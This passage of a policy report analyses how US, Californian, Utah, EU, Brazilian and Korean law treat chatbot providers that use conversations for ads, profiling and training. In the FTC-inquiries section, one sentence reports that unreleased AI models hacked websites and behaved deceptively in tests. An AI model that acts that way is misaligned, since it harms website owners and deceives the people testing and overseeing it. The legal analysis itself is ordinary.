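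Anthropic and Meta changed their chatbot terms openly. Anthropic asked users to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Meta announced its change in advance, though people could refuse only by giving up Meta AI. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), reads the FTC's warning as ruling out updates without prominent notice or consent. That leaves some doubt about whether notice is enough when users can refuse only by giving up the service.

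The warning is also only a blog post, which the FTC can withdraw. In letters to AI companies in January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that the agency had deleted a blog post and a staff paper about manipulative advertising, which had warned that companies could exploit people's attachment to a chatbot or make a promotion look like a friend's recommendation. The deletions did not change the law, but companies now have less reason to expect the FTC to enforce it against these practices.

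### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC has been investigating OpenAI since 2023. Its early questions covered how the company keeps and uses personal information, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*.

In September 2025 the FTC began a wider study of companion chatbots. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic or Microsoft. The study focuses on children and teenagers, but it also covers how companies make money from chatbots and share data (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). Such studies have no specific law enforcement purpose and can take years. The FTC can still use what it learns to open an investigation (Claims Journal, 2025).

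On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, documents about privacy policies, and records of security incidents. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may have little to do with advertising or profiling. But it shows that the FTC can examine the promises of a company without ads as closely as those of a company with them.

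### The complaint against Meta

On October 30, 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and children's groups asked the FTC to stop Meta from using AI chats to choose ads. According to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), they argued that the practice was unfair and deceptive because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships and Meta had not asked them to opt in. They also argued that Meta was already bound by a consent decree, a settlement with the FTC whose current form dates from 2020.

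The groups wanted the agency to suspend the program while it investigated, make Meta disclose its risk assessments, and publish the findings. They also asked it to finish a long-pending change to the 2020 order. The change would ban Meta from making money from minors' data.

Deception would be hard to prove because Meta had announced its plans. An unfairness case would depend partly on whether users could reasonably avoid the harm. Meta could argue that nobody has to use its assistant, and the groups could reply that people had come to rely on it before the terms changed. The consent decree may be the stronger ground if Meta broke it, because the FTC can seek fines for violating an order but generally not for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

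The request did not delay Meta, which began using the chats as planned.

### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting such things as preferences, behavior or psychological trends. The law covers companies above a certain size, including the large chatbot providers, whether or not they sell ads.

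In 2022 a state legislator asked whether people's right to know what a company has collected about them extends to conclusions the company reached by itself. Bonta and Lee answered that it does, unless the company can show that an exception applies. They give "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter" as examples of inferences. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) summarizes their test in two conditions:

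1. The company derived the inference from information that the law treats as personal.
2. The company used the inference to create a profile of the consumer.

If Clara lived in California and her provider had labelled her "probably pregnant" for advertising, she could demand to see the label. The company would normally have 45 days to respond, or up to 90 with an extension, but would not have to reveal trade secrets about how it reached the conclusion (Loeb & Loeb, 2022). The provider of an ad-free assistant would probably also have to show her the guess if the assistant stored it to personalize later replies. A provider probably would not have to disclose a guess that its system made while choosing one ad and then discarded, because the system built no profile.

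Clara's other rights are less useful against inferences. She can have a company delete information it collected from her, but this arguably doesn't include conclusions the company drew. Since 2023 she has been able to ask for corrections, but a probability is as hard to correct in California as in Europe. The law also exempts de-identified data, so it may not cover the copies of chats that providers keep for training. She can't sue over any of this, because the law allows private suits only over data breaches. The attorney general and a state privacy agency enforce the rest.

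### Selling data and selling ads

Californians can tell a company not to sell their personal information. Selling means giving it to another business for money or something else of value. OpenAI says the signals it uses to personalize ads stay within ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI updates privacy policy as ads expand in ChatGPT*. If that is accurate, OpenAI can earn money from users' chats without selling them in this sense.

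California later gave people the right to stop companies from sharing their data for "cross-context behavioral advertising". CookieYes' *What is cross-context behavioral advertising in CPRA?* quotes the definition, which covers ads based on a person's activity with businesses or services other than the one "with which the consumer intentionally interacts". Clara intentionally uses ChatGPT, so the definition doesn't cover ads that OpenAI shows her there because of her chats.

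A stroller shop might upload a customer list that includes Clara's email address so that OpenAI can show her the shop's ads. She can probably tell the shop to stop, because it is using her activity there to advertise to her somewhere else. California law therefore gives her more control over what a shop tells OpenAI about her than over ads based on what she tells ChatGPT.

Meta is harder to classify. It uses conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Instagram, which people might see as a separate service. But Meta owns both, so it can argue that it hasn't shared anything with a third party.

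California law partly closes this gap for sensitive information. Clara can tell a company to use her health data only to provide the service and for a few other permitted purposes, which should stop personalized ads based on a pregnancy. But she has to know about this right and use it, whereas a European provider needs her explicit consent before using the data for such ads.

California's law is less strict about contextual advertising. A copy of the statute published by the privacy company Prighter lists nonpersonalized ads shown during the current interaction among a company's accepted purposes, provided the company does not disclose the person's data to another third party or use it to build a profile. A provider that shows a stroller ad under a user's question about strollers would fail these conditions if it then added "expecting a baby" to the user's record.

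### State laws on chatbots

States are also passing laws specifically about chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 bills in 34 states in August 2026, and a later version of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker listed nearly 126 in 37 states. Most of the laws passed so far require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human or to respond safely when users talk about self-harm. California's SB 243, for example, sets disclosure and safety rules for companion chatbots, with extra protections for minors.

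The Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to label any ad in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. It also bars the provider from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. According to Mondaq's *New Utah AI Laws Change Disclosure Requirements and Identity Protections*, the provider also may not use what a person types to target ads, and may sell or share users' messages only in limited circumstances, such as with their consent.

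Utah's law on mental health chatbots rules out even contextual ads based on the conversation, and in that respect is stricter than the terms on which OpenAI shows generic ads in Europe. Each violation can cost up to $2,500, according to the National Law Review. If Utah counted each ad as a separate violation, 10,000 ads could cost $25 million. But the law may not apply to a general assistant, even when someone uses one to talk about depression.

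### Senator Markey's letters and bill

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. He asked whether they had commercial agreements that would influence how their chatbots are trained, and whether they used data from outside the chats. He also pointed out that a company can keep ads out of a conversation about a crisis and still use that conversation to choose an ad the next day, a problem OpenAI's announcement had not addressed.

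The companies had until February 12 to reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's principles would protect trust "rather than optimize for engagement", according to The Verge Today (2026). Some of his other questions now have answers, because Anthropic has pledged to remain ad-free and OpenAI later used data from advertisers.

Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) in March. Its definition of personal data includes inferences. In the version he introduced, if a provider knew that a user was under 18, or should have known from the circumstances, it could not:

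- advertise to the user through the chatbot;
- have the chatbot recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation;
- profile the user's personality or behavior;
- train models on the user's data, except to find and reduce risks of harm;
- use anything from earlier sessions to shape a reply.

Several of these limits would affect companies without ads. The rule on recommendations would cover commissions, and the last rule would effectively end memory for minors. The FTC could also seek fines for a first violation, which it generally can't do under its existing power.

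The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on August 5. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened or removed some provisions, including parents' right to sue. The bill still has to pass the full Senate and the House, which has already passed its own package on children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless".

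### Objections to the limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance and do little to protect children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), it argues that lawmakers are copying age checks, content restrictions and bans that did not work for social media. It prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

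Supporters of Markey's bill reply that the harm comes from how companies design chatbots and use children's data. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted by Capitol Releases, says chatbots keep children engaged so that companies can keep sending their data to advertisers and using it for training. Parental controls do little about that, since a parent can limit a child's hours but can't see what a company has inferred about the child.

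States define "chatbot" in very different ways, so the worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable. But a single strong federal law would solve that problem just as effectively as having no law at all. Markey's bill would not solve it, because it lets states pass stricter rules for minors.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects for the opposite reason. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, argues that rules only for minors will make companies collect more data, because they have to find out who is a minor, which could mean asking everyone for identity documents or a face scan. The group would give all users the same protection, which would make age checks unnecessary for this purpose. Protecting everyone would also cost providers far more, since only adults see ChatGPT's ads.

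Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, supports the bill because it does not require age checks, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. Courts have struck down similar child-safety laws that required them. Providers might still check ages to avoid being accused of ignoring obvious signs that a user was a child.

### South Korea and Brazil

When Meta began using AI chats for ads, it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. South Korea's privacy regulator had fined Google and Meta in 2022 for using people's online behavior for ads without valid consent. Meta may have expected the regulator to object again, though its decision does not prove that the practice would have been illegal there.

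OpenAI began showing ads in Brazil on August 4, 2026. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reports that the company made the use of chat history for ads the default setting. Later that month, OpenAI launched ads without personalization in much of Europe.

Brazil also has a general data protection law, which resembles the GDPR and recognizes both consent and legitimate interests. OpenAI's defaults therefore probably differ less because of the wording of the two laws than because of how courts and regulators have applied them. Europe's highest court has ruled against Meta's personalized ads, but its ruling does not bind Brazilian courts.

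### Which practices would be lawful?

The table applies the American and European rules to practices that providers describe. Courts have not ruled on most of these practices, so the entries are estimates.

| Practice | US federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads based on the current chat | Yes, if the company keeps its promises | Yes | Probably, unless the chat reveals sensitive data |
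| Ads based on past chats and inferred traits | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but users can see the profile and limit the use of sensitive data | Only with consent |
| Ads aimed at a shop's customer list | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, until the customer opts out | Probably only with consent |
| Training on chats by default | Yes, if the company discloses it | Yes, with notice | Disputed |
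| Storing chats with no time limit | Yes, if the company discloses it | Only as long as reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose | Only as long as a purpose requires it |

OpenAI's use of chat history by default in Brazil shows that it considers the practice defensible there, but a Brazilian court might disagree. In South Korea, Meta could probably defend ads based on AI chats more easily if it first asked users for consent.
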